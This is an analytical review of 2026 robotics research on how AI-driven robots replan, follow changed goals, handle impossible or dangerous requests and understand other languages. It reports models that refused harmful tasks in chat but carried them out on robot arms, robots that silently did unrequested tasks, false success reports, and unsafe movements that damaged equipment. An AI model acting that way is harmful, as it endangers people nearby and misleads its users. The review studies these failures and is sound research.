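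Replanning around an obstacle that the robot cannot see stayed poor. In one of Berman and colleagues' simulated tasks, a four-legged robot has to reach a visible goal while invisible walls block the direct path. The only sign of a wall is that the robot stops getting closer. Opus 4.6 scored 15% and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 3%. On a task where the model could see that a turn had fallen short and had to correct it, Opus 4.7 gained 24 points. Berman and colleagues read this as a change in the kind of failure, with better correction of visible errors and worse replanning around hidden ones. I would not lean heavily on the 12-point drop, because

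 the whole suite seems to have had 100 trials per model and condition, which would be about nine for each of its eleven tasks. A camera behind and above the robot helped on the invisible walls, so part of the difficulty may be keeping track of the robot's own position.

Extra steps can greatly improve success on tabletop tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra on 12 sets of robot tasks and on most of them allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. On RoboDojo, the two-armed benchmark that Zhang and colleagues also used, success roughly tripled. But Astra had also studied successful demonstrations of the tasks before the test and written itself a package of notes, reference movements and small programs, which it could consult in every trial. The packages typically included recovery procedures that matched symptoms of failure with corrective actions.

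| Benchmark and help | Usual number of steps | Up to ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, no demonstrations | 15.6% | – |
| RoboDojo, with demonstrations | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| RoboLab, no demonstrations | 57.1% | 69.2% |

The first RoboDojo figure comes from a separate experiment on the harness. The demonstrations cannot by themselves explain the rise from 27.6% to 81.9%, because Astra had them in both cases. They may still have made the extra steps more productive, and filling the empty cell would show whether they did. Results on RoboLab, which has no training demonstrations, suggest that extra steps help on their own, though the gain was much smaller. The gain was smaller still on a long-distance navigation benchmark, where the score rose from 25.4% to 28.9%, so extra steps do little for a robot that has lost track of its route.

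When extra steps did help, Astra usually changed its method. In a task of folding a pair of glasses, it switched to approaching from the side, tested its grip with a small lift, and finished after the usual limit had passed. Such long attempts are harder to sustain on real hardware. An average RoboDojo trial with the larger allowance took over three hours, nearly all of it computation while the simulator waited. Real robots overheated during long trials, and contact with a table could trigger a protective stop that ended the attempt.

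### What the perturbation traces show

A model that succeeds on its fifth attempt may have worked out what was wrong, or it may just have kept trying. To tell which, Zhang and colleagues interfered with Astra's cameras and movements without explaining what they had done. They chose eight scenes in which Astra could already pick up a named object, and ran each scene once per condition.

| What the researchers changed | Successes |
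|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 8 |
| Turned the images upside down | 8 of 8 |
| Mirrored the images left to right | 6 of 8 |
| Removed the head camera | 6 of 8 |
| Left only the right wrist camera | 3 of 8 |
| Moved the arm about 10 cm off target at random | 3 of 8 |
| Reversed the signs of the position coordinates | 4 of 8 |

The random errors test something different from the reversed coordinates. They change with every movement, so the model has no rule to learn and can only measure each miss and correct it. In one such trial, Astra wrote that "the position missed by 129 mm", tried again and eventually grasped the object. The harness had reported the size of the miss, so this is ordinary feedback control, though a planner still has to use the report.

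Reversed coordinates follow a consistent rule, which a model could in principle discover and then apply. In one successful trial, Astra moved the arm toward a pair of scissors and saw the near edge of the table from the wrist camera. It wrote that its estimate of forward and back "was reversed". The software rejected its next target as out of reach, and after several smaller corrections Astra lifted the scissors on its nineteenth call. The note is good evidence that an observation changed the plan, but it doesn't show that Astra had worked out the whole rule. The tool description also gave a clue by listing permitted heights as negative numbers.

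Zhang and colleagues interpret these results cautiously. They didn't compare Astra with a version that had its earlier text removed, so the traces can't show that it relied on memory of the episode. They also didn't run a trained motor policy under the same conditions, and one might have recovered too without writing anything down. Because they selected scenes that Astra had already solved, the undisturbed score was bound to be perfect.

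### Following a person who changes the goal

The best-known demonstration of a changed goal is a single episode in Huang and colleagues' kitchen experiments. A person gives the robot a new goal partway through a task and later says "finish the previous task". The planner switches correctly both times. In another episode, a person says "please stop" and the planner chooses "done". Huang and colleagues report no success rate, so these episodes don't show how often the planner responds correctly.

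They describe the switching as unprompted, which is only partly right. The prompt for the kitchen planner that talks with people contains closer examples than the tea and the energy bar. One user turns down kettle chips and asks for an apple, and another rejects a fruit and asks for something else. A third decides to keep a lime soda that the robot has already picked up to throw away, and the robot puts it down. So the prompt shows a robot abandoning one goal for another, and the lime soda example is fairly close to a request to stop. But no example has a user return to an abandoned task. To handle such a request, the planner must work out from the context which task the user means and what remains of it, and this ability seems to be the untaught part.

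Huang and colleagues' appendix describes a cleaner case, though it is also a single episode. On the simulated tabletop, a person gave a new instruction in the middle of a plan. The planner wrote out a new goal state and solved the new task, even though nobody interrupts the robot in that prompt's examples.

A robot may be slow to stop even when its planner understands "please stop." In Inner Monologue, the planner chooses a new skill only after the current one ends, so the request may have to wait for the arm to finish. Newer planners can also be slow. Berman and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn with a high reasoning setting. An operator held an emergency stop throughout the real-robot trials in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*. A developer can also write "stop" as a formal rule that software enforces outside the model.

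In many newer systems, the planner passes its decision to a second model. Hi Robot, a 2025 system that Zhang and colleagues cite, has a language model write sub-goals in words for a VLA to carry out. Even if the planner adopts a new goal, the VLA may ignore it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested whether policies follow the instruction by naming a different object in it while leaving the scene unchanged. The trained policies completed the task with the original object in 69.5% to 95.3% of trials and with the newly named one in 0.0% to 11.5%. They had apparently learned what to do from how the scene looked. The researchers changed the instruction before the robot started, so the test doesn't measure a mid-task switch, but a policy that ignores the instruction at the start is unlikely to follow a new one later.

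*RoboThink* (2026) did correct the task after the robot had begun. After a trained policy had carried out three short runs of movements toward the wrong task, it completed the corrected task in only 7% of episodes. The new instruction was right, but the arm was now in a position from which the policy had not learned to do that task. When the software reversed the robot's movements before letting the policy continue, success rose to 91%, and it reached 100% with Cosmos Policy, a motor policy built on a video model. When the software waited to reverse the movements until a supervising agent reported that the robot was off task, success was only 56% with the first policy and 76% with Cosmos Policy.

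This is an impressive improvement for a simple trick, and it suggests that much of the difficulty of switching comes from the robot's position rather than the language. The trick works because the movements were reversible, so the arm could return a block to its place by retracing its path. It wouldn't work for actions that can't be undone this way, such as pouring milk from a carton.

Small tests with people agree with the demonstrations. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) found that a robot assistant chose correctly in all eight trials at first, and in six of eight when a person then corrected it, for instance by asking for a different size of tool. The system also checked its own movements by camera. In one configuration, this checking lowered task success from 94% to 72% because it wrongly reported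 failures.

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) describes a test that separates following a correction from merely trying again. Gemini 3.1 Pro watched videos of failed attempts and wrote a correction of one or two sentences for each. The researchers made an inverted version of each correction, with every direction, grip and timing reversed, and reran the task with each version. A policy that uses the correction should do better with the real version than with the inverted one. If both help equally, the second attempt probably succeeded by luck.

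*One Word, Different Action* (2026) applies similar logic to real robots. It measures whether a decision stays the same when a rewording leaves the task unchanged, and whether it changes when the rewording changes the task. Both measures are necessary because a robot that never changes its decision would get a perfect score on the first, and one that reacts to every stray word could do well on the second. Neither Huang and colleagues' episodes nor a simple count of successful switches would reveal that a robot was reacting to stray words.

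### Ignored feedback, false reports and irreversible mistakes

In the simplest failure, the planner receives the right information but keeps to its original plan. Huang and colleagues saw their planners propose skills for objects missing from the scene description. New text only shifts the probabilities of the planner's next output, and the original instruction and the plan so far may still outweigh it.

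In other cases the feedback is wrong. Without a separate success detector, a general model often has to judge from images whether it has succeeded. When Astra was hanging mugs on a rack, it treated an overlap between a handle and a peg in the camera image as proof that a mug was hanging, and the mug ended up on the table. In Berman and colleagues' trials with a real four-legged robot, older models reported getting closer to a table while walking away from it. Better replanning would not have helped, because a planner does not change course when it has wrongly judged that it succeeded.

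A model can also detect that something is wrong but misidentify the cause. In a jigsaw task, Astra reported that four pieces formed the required rectangle but noted that the trial hadn't ended. Its further adjustments pulled the pieces apart without closing the remaining gaps. As a sink overflowed in a simulated apartment, it kept pushing a tap handle that it needed to turn. More attempts help little in these cases, because each one repeats the same wrong diagnosis.

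Some mistakes can't be undone. When a cup tipped over during pouring, Astra set it upright and resumed, but the liquid was already on the table and the trial failed with most of its steps unused. Corrections can also do damage. After putting away a laptop and hanging up a pair of headphones, Astra went back to adjust one earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own trials on real robots because Astra repeatedly ordered unsafe or physically unreasonable movements, some of which damaged equipment.

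## Proposing another goal, asking or declining

Retrying doesn't help when the robot cannot or should not do what it was asked. The object may be missing or too heavy, or the request may be dangerous. Inner Monologue reports the best-known case of a planner getting past an impossible step, in which a person helped.

### The heavy block

Huang and colleagues made a purple block too heavy for a tabletop robot's arm, then asked the robot to "put any two blocks inside the purple bowl". The planner chose the purple block, and the arm failed to lift it. When a person said "the purple block is too heavy", the planner proposed to "find a lighter block" and then completed the task. Huang and colleagues present this as a planner proposing its own goal after the old one became infeasible.

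To get this far, the system had to notice that the lift had failed, learn why, and choose a substitute that still served the user's purpose. The person supplied the reason. A success detector could not have supplied it, because it reports "[success: no]" whether the block is too heavy, glued to the table or slightly to the left of the gripper. The planner had learned from the tabletop prompts to repeat a failed action, which helps after a missed grasp but not when the arm can't lift the block, so without the hint it might well have kept trying.

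The hint also revealed much of the answer, since "too heavy" readily suggests "lighter". The user had asked for any two blocks, so the original goal was feasible all along, and the planner only had to replace the block that was too heavy.

The planner used a remark about weight to choose the next object, apparently without a similar example to follow. That is an untaught capability, but a smaller one than inventing a new goal.

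It would be easy to test how much the hint mattered, because the planner works from text. A researcher could rerun the planner from the moment of failure, once with no remark and once with a different one, such as "the purple block is glued to the table". A planner that uses the stated cause should respond to the glue remark by looking for another block, but not specifically a lighter one.

### Four possible outputs

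Suppose a user asks for a Coke and there is none on the counter. The planner has roughly four options.

| Output | What the robot does | When this is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a subgoal | Opens the fridge to look for a Coke | The user wants the fridge left shut |
| Proposing a substitute | Reports that there is no Coke and offers a Pepsi | There is a Coke in the fridge |
| Silently replacing the goal | Brings a Pepsi and reports success | Almost always, because the user didn't agree to it |
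| Giving up | Reports that there is no Coke and stops | There is a Coke in the fridge |

A robot can ask the user a question before any of these. Some planners use conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating a model's confidence, to decide when to ask.

The same planner output can belong in different rows. When the user asks for "any two blocks", finding a lighter block is another way to reach the goal. Had the user asked for the purple block by name, the lighter block would have been a substitute, and the robot should have checked before using it. To classify what the planner did, the reader therefore needs the instruction and what the robot told the user, as well as a transcript of the planner's output.

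### The covered bowl

In a demonstration from August 2026, a robot added a subgoal without a hint. It was controlled by GEN-1.5, a model from the robotics company Generalist that can learn a task from a single human example. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, Generalist's researchers told it to place a block in a bowl covered with a piece of paper, and it removed the paper although nobody had directly asked it to. The day after Generalist announced the model, the independent evaluator Robocurve found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could do the same while controlling a robot directly. Opus 5 took seven minutes, while the specialised model took seven seconds.

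These demonstrations are better evidence than the heavy block in one respect, because nobody told either model what was in the way. But they came without success rates, and they don't establish that the behaviour was missing from the training data. Uncovering a container is a common household action, and GEN-1.5 learned from a large amount of physical data.

Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive and a co-author of *Inner Monologue*, went further, telling Understanding Robots that GEN-1.5's results were "washing away" people's worry that all the generalisation in such systems came from the language model. The covered bowl is poor support for that view, because Opus 5, a general model, also worked out that the paper had to be removed. The behaviour alone therefore doesn't show whether it came from GEN-1.5's physical data or its language training.

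A robot can also be wrong to clear an obstacle. Somebody may have covered the bowl on purpose, for example to let dough rise. A fair test would include a few covers that should stay on, since a model that always removes whatever lies on top of a bowl would pass the test with the paper.

### Robots that quietly do something else

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, measured silent replacement directly. They used a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate. After every step, their software checked whether the robot had completed any of the ten, whatever the instruction was. They gave two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T, a VLA, instructions the robot could not carry out, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red".

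Neither version held still in any of its 200 episodes. One completed an unrequested kitchen task in 61% of them, and the other in 73%. A benchmark that checks only for the requested task would record a failure but not what the robot did instead, such as turning on the stove.

Given an empty instruction, six policies started moving in every episode, and five of them completed some task in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. Yet when the two GR00T versions received a feasible instruction, they carried out the right task more than 90% of the time. In this kitchen, language determined which task the robot did but not whether it acted. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every instruction comes with a demonstration of movement. Some developers even delete the moments when the robot is motionless from the data.

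A planner that passes sub-goals to a VLA therefore can't rely on the VLA to flag an impossible one, and if the planner misses the problem, probably nothing else will catch it.

Jang and colleagues tried several remedies. Putting "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction stopped none of the six policies, and it cut one policy's success on ordinary tasks from 75.5% to 1%. They also trained GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty or meaningless. The policies from three training runs never completed a task on such input. But when an instruction named an object that wasn't there, they always started moving and completed some task in 66% to 70% of episodes. The policies had learned to recognise sentences that don't look like tasks, which is much easier than recognising tasks that can't be done.

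A software gate did better on empty and meaningless input. It compares the movements the policy plans for an instruction with those it plans for an empty one, and holds the arm still if the two are nearly the same. On five of the policies, it blocked between 0% and 5% of valid instructions. On π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, it blocked 22% of valid instructions and let through 34% of the nonsense ones, so a developer would have to check the gate separately for each policy.

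### When failure looks like refusal

An incompetent robot is easy to mistake for a cautious one. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) contains 1,413 flawed instructions, each with one of four problems: a contradiction, a missing object, a false statement about where things are, or a physically impossible action. It tests eight VLAs on them and pairs each trial with a valid version of the task that starts from the same scene.

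The faulty instructions reduced completion of the original task by 17 to 56 percentage points. OpenVLA, an open-source model, had the largest drop, from 78.7% to 22.5%, so on these figures alone it looks like the most careful of the eight models.

Hou and colleagues also looked at how the arm moved in trials where a model completed the valid version and failed the faulty one. On average, the arm still made 59% to 74% of its normal approach to the original object, and the size of its movements fell by only 13% to 37%. They call this pattern "Failed Persistence". Often the robot kept pursuing the task and then missed. The results varied a lot between episodes, so in some failures the robot may have come closer to actually stopping.

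People misname things, so a robot that responds to a faulty instruction by picking up the only plausible object may be doing what the user wanted. But a robot that guesses without telling the user is still replacing the goal, and it will do the same when the guess is wrong.

Hou and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to check an instruction's premises and not to act if they found a conflict. OpenVLA's completion rate then fell by 5.4 percentage points on faulty tasks, but by 20.2 points on valid ones. For π0-FAST, another VLA, the rates fell by 20.8 and 38.8 points. This general decline would have looked like an improvement in a test with only faulty instructions.

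### Detection rates and false alarms

Developers can train a robot to question a false premise. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA on pairs of valid and false-premise instructions to detect false premises, tell the user about them and suggest plausible alternatives. They report that detection accuracy improved by 58.89% over baselines and that successful responses to false-premise requests rose by 27.89%. The training is useful, but the behavior it produces is taught, so it isn't an example of an untaught capability. Neither figure measures how often the model questions a valid request.

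That second error matters in searches too. *VLN-NF* (2026) tests navigation robots on instructions to find things that aren't there. One camera image can't establish that a room has no red chair, so the robot has to look around before it reports the chair missing. Adding a "not found" action to an existing navigation model can make it give up too early. The benchmark's score therefore accounts for whether the robot reached the right place and explored it.

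A test of declining needs two numbers:

detection rate = impossible requests that the robot declines, questions or answers with a proposed substitute ÷ all impossible requests

false-alarm rate = possible requests that the robot wrongly declines or questions ÷ all possible requests

A robot that refuses everything scores 100% on both. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance, because most requests in daily life are possible. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are impossible, and the robot detects 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It objects correctly 18 times and wrongly 98 times, so about 84% of its objections are mistaken, and users would soon stop listening to it.

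The heavy block could become a proper test of this kind. The blocks should look identical and start in the same positions in every scene, and nobody should give a hint.

| Scene | "Put any two blocks in the bowl" | "Put the purple block in the bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| All blocks are light | Do it | Do it |
| Only the purple block is too heavy | Use two other blocks | Report the problem or offer another block |
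| All blocks are too heavy | Report the problem and stop | Report the problem and stop |

The robot can't see weight, so it has to try at least once, and the number of attempts before it changes course is worth recording. Another scene, in which the purple block is light but slips on the first attempt, would show whether the planner gives up too soon. Scorers should count substitutions the robot didn't mention separately from honest refusals and failed attempts. They also need a record of what the robot told the user, because video of the arm alone won't show whether the user accepted a substitute or the robot chose it on its own.

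### Dangerous requests in chat and on a robot

A robot should decline some requests even when it can carry them out. Robocurve built the RoboHarm benchmark to test whether robots do so. One of its five tasks involves violence against a doll. The other four look like ordinary chores but could cause a fire, an explosion, an electric shock or poisoning.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave these tasks to seven general models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They kept the models and tasks the same and changed how each model received the request and what it had to produce. These are the results from text and from a simulated two-armed robot:

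| What the model was asked to produce | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Written instructions for a user | 73% |
| A written plan, after being told it controls a robot | 84% |
| A control program, without camera images | 25% |
| Gripper movements, from camera images | 19% |
| Gripper movements, with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Joint angles, from camera images | 19% |

For three of the four dangerous chores, models given a list of the objects on the table refused 172 of 210 requests for a written plan (see the row with the object list). With the same list and control of the gripper, they refused none. A failure to recognise the objects therefore can't explain why the models refuse less on a robot.

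Six of the models also controlled a real robot. They refused in 18% of 612 trials when commanding the gripper, close to the rate in simulation. Three of them also commanded the joints directly and refused in 41% of 252 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

Both Claude models complied with every user's text request about the doll, yet the doll task drew more refusals than any other task on the real robot, so models aren't always more careful in chat than when they control a robot arm. In 35 of the 69 doll refusals that came before the robot moved, the model refused because the doll might be a real infant. A clearer view of the doll might therefore have led to fewer refusals.

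In other trials the models misidentified the object, or identified it without working out the danger. Fable 5.1 read the warning labels in 21 of 22 trials of one task and went ahead in 18 of those. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes recognised the doll and carried out the instruction anyway, although it had refused every time when given the same list of objects in text. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training in text does not carry over to action. Their simulated results depend on a language model's labels, and each task had only one wording. The benchmark also lacks matched harmless tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the models refuse reasonable requests.

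GPT-6 Astra's record should be read carefully because Robocurve's results changed within weeks. In the company's first report, published on 18 September, Astra refused 2 of 100 trials and none of the 20 with the doll, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. Fable 5.1 refused all 20 of its doll trials and no others.

Sun and colleagues' larger study in October gives a different result for the doll. Models commanding the real robot's gripper refused 70 of 118 doll trials, though GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of their 40. The other four models, including Astra, therefore refused 70 of 78. If those four had about equal numbers of trials, Astra must have refused more than half of its own. The harness or the prompt may have changed between the two studies. Either way, the finding that Astra refuses 2% of harmful requests is a result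 from one test and shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

The September results also included a specialised VLA, MolmoAct2, which completed only 6 of the 71 dangerous tasks it attempted. Robocurve attributes this to a lack of ability, since the model had completed none of 100 trials on the company's StationeryBench eight days earlier. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports on a later Robocurve test that kept some of the RoboHarm tasks and changed others. In that test, five models attempted the dangerous task in 81 of 300 trials (27%) when they saw unaltered camera images. The lower figure doesn't show that robots have become safer, because the set of models and some of the tasks differ from September's.

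### Asking before the arm moves

Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, looked for a cause in the harness, which is the same software that Robocurve uses. On every turn, the harness has the model choose the next movement toward the user's goal. The model can also call a "give_up" function, but the instructions reserve it for goals that "cannot be achieved". They provide no way to decline a goal that the robot could achieve but shouldn't.

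Grover had Astra control a cheap arm on three tasks that would leave something harmful within reach of a child or a pet. Astra refused none of the 15 trials. It attempted them all and completed four. In the other 11 it called "give_up" because it had trouble handling the object, never because of the danger. Counting these as refusals would have given a refusal rate of 73%.

Grover then gave the same model the opening camera images from each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 times. It agreed to all 15 harmless requests in the same scenes, such as putting the item somewhere safe, so there were no false alarms. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals run from 80% to 100% for detection and from 0% to 20% for false alarms.

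The model reached the safer answer without much more reasoning. It used a median of 39 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) when it was asked with only the instruction to go on, and 35 before its first movement when it was not asked. While controlling the arm, it mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 calls. Nearly all its cautious remarks were about its own movements, such as lifting a blade to avoid dragging it.

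These results fit Grover's explanation that the model can recognise the danger but the loop never prompts it to check. They don't prove that explanation, because Grover did not vary the loop. Asking "would you carry it out?" also encourages the model to judge safety, and a line about safety in the ordinary prompt might have worked just as well. The harmless requests were clearly harmless, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for borderline ones, such as moving a knife to a table where a child is doing homework.

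Grover tested the question only before the first movement, using recorded images. The question might not reveal a danger that appears halfway through a task, and the models seldom detect one on their own. Of the 214 safety refusals that Sun and colleagues recorded on the real robot, only 12 came after the robot had started, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first image.

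## Commands in other languages and other unfamiliar input

A robot can receive a harmless, feasible request in a form that none of its examples cover. In one Inner Monologue episode, a person gave a new instruction in written Chinese, although the skill descriptions and the examples in the prompt were in English. The planner restated the instruction as a concrete goal in English and chose new steps to reach it. Huang and colleagues connect this to language models' ability to translate without further training.

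Part of this behaviour was probably taught. In the simulated tabletop version, the planner starts every task by turning the instruction into a list of sub-goals, each requiring one object to be on top of another. Doing this from a Chinese instruction was new, but once the English goal is in the context, the remaining steps are ordinary planning in English.

### From a foreign command to a skill

If the user speaks, software first has to transcribe the command. Accents, background noise and switching between languages cause errors, and some languages have little speech recognition software. A transcription error is hard to catch later because the result may be a sensible command for something else. Huang and colleagues avoided this stage by using text.

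The planner also has to get the names of objects right, and mistakes are easy to make. *RT-2* (2023) lists the commands Google used to test its VLA, and one in French asks the robot to move "les frites verts", apparently a translation of "green chips". The robot's kitchen had bags of potato chips, but "frites" are French fries, and "verts" should be the feminine "vertes".

Translation can also change the numbers in a command, which matters more than bad grammar because the robot may then move the wrong distance. In *ReLI*, Nwankwo and Özdenizci (2025) describe a planning system that uses OpenAI's GPT models to direct a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. They checked translated robot commands in 42 languages and found error rates on numbers and similar details of 9.5% for GPT and 8.4% for NLLB, a dedicated translation system.

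The planner then has to express the goal as skills the robot has. When a GPT model produced actions directly from the user's words, 32% were invalid. The full ReLI system first converts the command into a fixed format, with fields such as action type, object and distance, and 2% of its actions were invalid. Outside robotics, *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026) found that choosing the wrong operation or entity explains a much larger share of failures in languages with less text on the web.

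Finally, the robot has to reply in the user's language and understand the answer. ReLI asks for approval before it carries out a plan with several steps. In one exchange, the user replied in Chuvash, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, with a sentence meaning "That's correct, but do not execute the plans!" ReLI treated the reply as a rejection, whereas a program that only looked for a word of agreement would have carried out the plan.

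### ReLI's results in 140 languages

Nwankwo and Özdenizci tested ReLI in 140 languages and logged more than 70,000 interactions, in simulation and in a laboratory. Most tasks involved driving somewhere, moving in a set pattern or reporting what the camera saw. Averaging their published scores by group gives a surprisingly small gap:

| Languages | Number | Average task success | Lowest | Highest |
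|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely written | 52 | 94.4% | Croatian, 87.6% | English, 99.2% |
| Little digital text | 60 | 92.4% | Tibetan and Bambara-Dioula, 87.6% | Sundanese, 98.1% |
| Creoles, vernaculars and vulnerable languages | 28 | 91.5% | Phoenician, 78.1% | Nigerian Pidgin, 97.9% |

I would not rely on the three-point gap, because GPT models both translated most of the commands from English and interpreted them. A model may well interpret its own clumsy Tibetan more accurately than a Tibetan speaker's. Phoenician has had no native speakers for many centuries, so nobody could have supplied ordinary commands in it.

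Some of the score differences are also hard to attribute to the languages themselves. Bosnian scored 97.5% and Croatian 87.6%, although their speakers understand each other easily. A gap of that size could come from differences in the tasks or translations, or from chance, and the published results do not include the number of trials for each language.

The study's most useful commands came from 34 people who wrote or spoke to the robots in languages they knew fluently. They contributed 376 commands in 15 languages, from 69 in English to eight in Italian. In Persian, task success was 82.3% on 17 commands from one person, compared with 97.3% in the main benchmark. In Arabic, it was higher than in the benchmark, at 98.0% on 11 commands compared with 92.1%. Running 11 commands once each can't produce a rate of 98.0%, so the figure must come from repeated runs or some other averaging. A dozen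 or so commands from one speaker are too few to show much about how well the robots handle a language.

Nwankwo and Özdenizci also used these commands to compare ways of handling the language:

| Method | Correct interpretation | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Produce actions directly from the command | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| Translate into English, then plan | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Full ReLI, without translating first | 94.6% | 94.3% |
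| Full ReLI, without user approval | 90.2% | 72.4% |

Restating the command helps, but the restatement doesn't have to be in English. ReLI's fixed format did better, perhaps because it avoids losing information in a separate translation step. As the last row shows, much of ReLI's final task success score depends on a user who reads the plan and rejects bad ones, so the score doesn't measure the planner alone.

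### VLAs and foreign words

A VLA has no such intermediate step, so it produces no written goal that it or anyone else could check. The model it was built on may be able to translate "manzana" as "apple", but the robot training has usually connected movements only to English words. Whether "manzana" leads to the right movement depends on how close the VLA's internal representation of it is to that of "apple".

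In 2023, Google tested RT-2 on eight "color and multilingual" commands, five of which contained Spanish, German or French. Two of these were English sentences with a Spanish phrase at the end, such as "move apple to vaso verde". RT-2's web training data included captions in 109 languages. Each model ran each command five times. The larger version of RT-2 succeeded in 58% of its 40 runs, the smaller version in 35%, and RT-1, which was not trained on web data, in 28%.

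Google published only the combined score of 58%, or about 23 successes in 40 runs. The success rate on the 25 runs with foreign words could therefore be anywhere from 32%, if all 15 English runs succeeded, to 92%, if none did. The test is decent evidence that web training helped with the group of commands as a whole, but it doesn't show how well RT-2 followed Spanish.

There have been few measurements since then, and they rely heavily on simulation and machine translation. *Language and Planning in Robotic Navigation* (2025) compares language models on navigation instructions in English and machine-translated Arabic. In June 2026, two research groups each presented what they called the first systematic study of VLAs in several languages.

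*When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026) translated the commands for the LIBERO household tasks from English into nine other languages and tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA trained with a different method. Both models succeeded about 97% of the time in English. In the other languages, average success ranged from 51% in Arabic to 65% in French, with both extremes from OpenVLA-OFT. The scores vary in steps of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests 500 runs per language in each of the four groups of tasks.

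Even 51% overstates the policies' understanding, because in many LIBERO scenes the robot can guess the task from the objects in view. The Goal group removes this clue by using the same objects and layout for ten different tasks, and there the two policies succeeded only 6% to 17% of the time in the foreign languages. A robot that always did the same one of the ten tasks would score about 10%.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English*, added the control that this calls for, a run with no instruction at all. These are the drops from each policy's English score on the Goal tasks, in percentage points:

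| Policy | Chinese | French | Russian | Arabic | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| π0.5 | 78.0 | 84.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| Cosmos Policy | 89.0 | 46.5 | 81.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| VLA built on Qwen3-VL | 2.0 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 75.0 | 92.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT scored exactly the same with a command in any of the four languages as with no command. The last policy combines Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model trained on a lot of Chinese, with a movement generator in the style of NVIDIA's GR00T. It scored 97.5% in English and 95.5% in Chinese, although its robot training included no Chinese commands. This is much stronger evidence of an untaught capability than the Inner Monologue episode, because the scene gave no clue to the task and the scores are consistent with 200 runs per language.

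However, Qwen3-VL was also trained on other languages, and the same policy scored 10.5% in French, so a policy can't always use what its base model learned. The movement generator matters too, since another policy that combines Qwen3-VL with a different movement generator lost 32 points in Chinese.

The main difficulty seems to be identifying what the command refers to. Dong and colleagues sorted 100 failures by the first stage that went irreparably wrong, which was the movement toward the target in 53 cases and the grasp in 18. When Chen and colleagues put the key English nouns and verbs back into the foreign sentences, the Qwen3-VL policy's loss in French shrank from 87 points to 30.5.

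Dong and colleagues added a prompt telling the VLAs to reason in English first, as the planner did. OpenVLA-OFT's average in Chinese rose from 51.7% to 56.8%, but π0.5's fell slightly, and results in most other languages didn't improve. A policy that outputs only movements can't write out the English sentence before acting.

Training on other languages works better. Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen3-VL policy on translated questions about ordinary images as well as on the robot data, and added a penalty that pulled the representations of different languages together. Success on the Goal tasks rose from 10.5% to 77.5% in French and from 22.5% to 92.0% in Arabic. But this training teaches the system to handle those languages, so the resulting ability is not untaught.

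Translating commands into English before they reach the VLA might be enough for many uses. When Dong and colleagues translated their foreign commands back into English, the policies' predictions matched those for the original commands 98% to 99% of the time. But Google Translate had produced those foreign commands, and ReLI's results with native speakers suggest that a person's own phrasing would be harder to translate.

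### A paired test

A fair comparison between languages should keep everything else the same. The tester chooses a scene and a goal, runs the task with an English command, puts every object back, and runs it again with a Yoruba command. Google compared four models in a similar way for RT-2, running them one after another in the same conditions. The order of the languages should vary at random, so that a fading battery or changing light doesn't always put the same language at a disadvantage.

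Native speakers should write the commands after seeing a picture of the desired result. If they see the English sentence, they may produce a translation that nobody would say. A second speaker can check that each command is natural and fits only one goal. Each scene should allow several tasks, and some runs should have no command. Otherwise, a robot that ignores language could do well.

Suppose 100 such pairs give these invented results:

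| | Yoruba command succeeds | Yoruba command fails |
|---|---|---|
| English command succeeds | 70 | 14 |
| English command fails | 4 | 12 |

The robot succeeded 84 times in English and 74 times in Yoruba. In 82 pairs the two languages gave the same result, perhaps because the scene was easy or the object was out of reach. The ten-point difference comes entirely from the other 18 pairs, in which the robot succeeded only in English 14 times and only in Yoruba four times.

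If language made no difference, each of those 18 pairs would be as likely to favour Yoruba as English, like a coin toss. Eighteen tosses give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 about 3% of the time, so chance is a fairly poor explanation. This is McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. With b pairs favouring one language and c favouring the other, there is also a quick approximation for larger samples:

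(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here it gives 100 ÷ 18, or about 5.6. Values above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if language made no difference.

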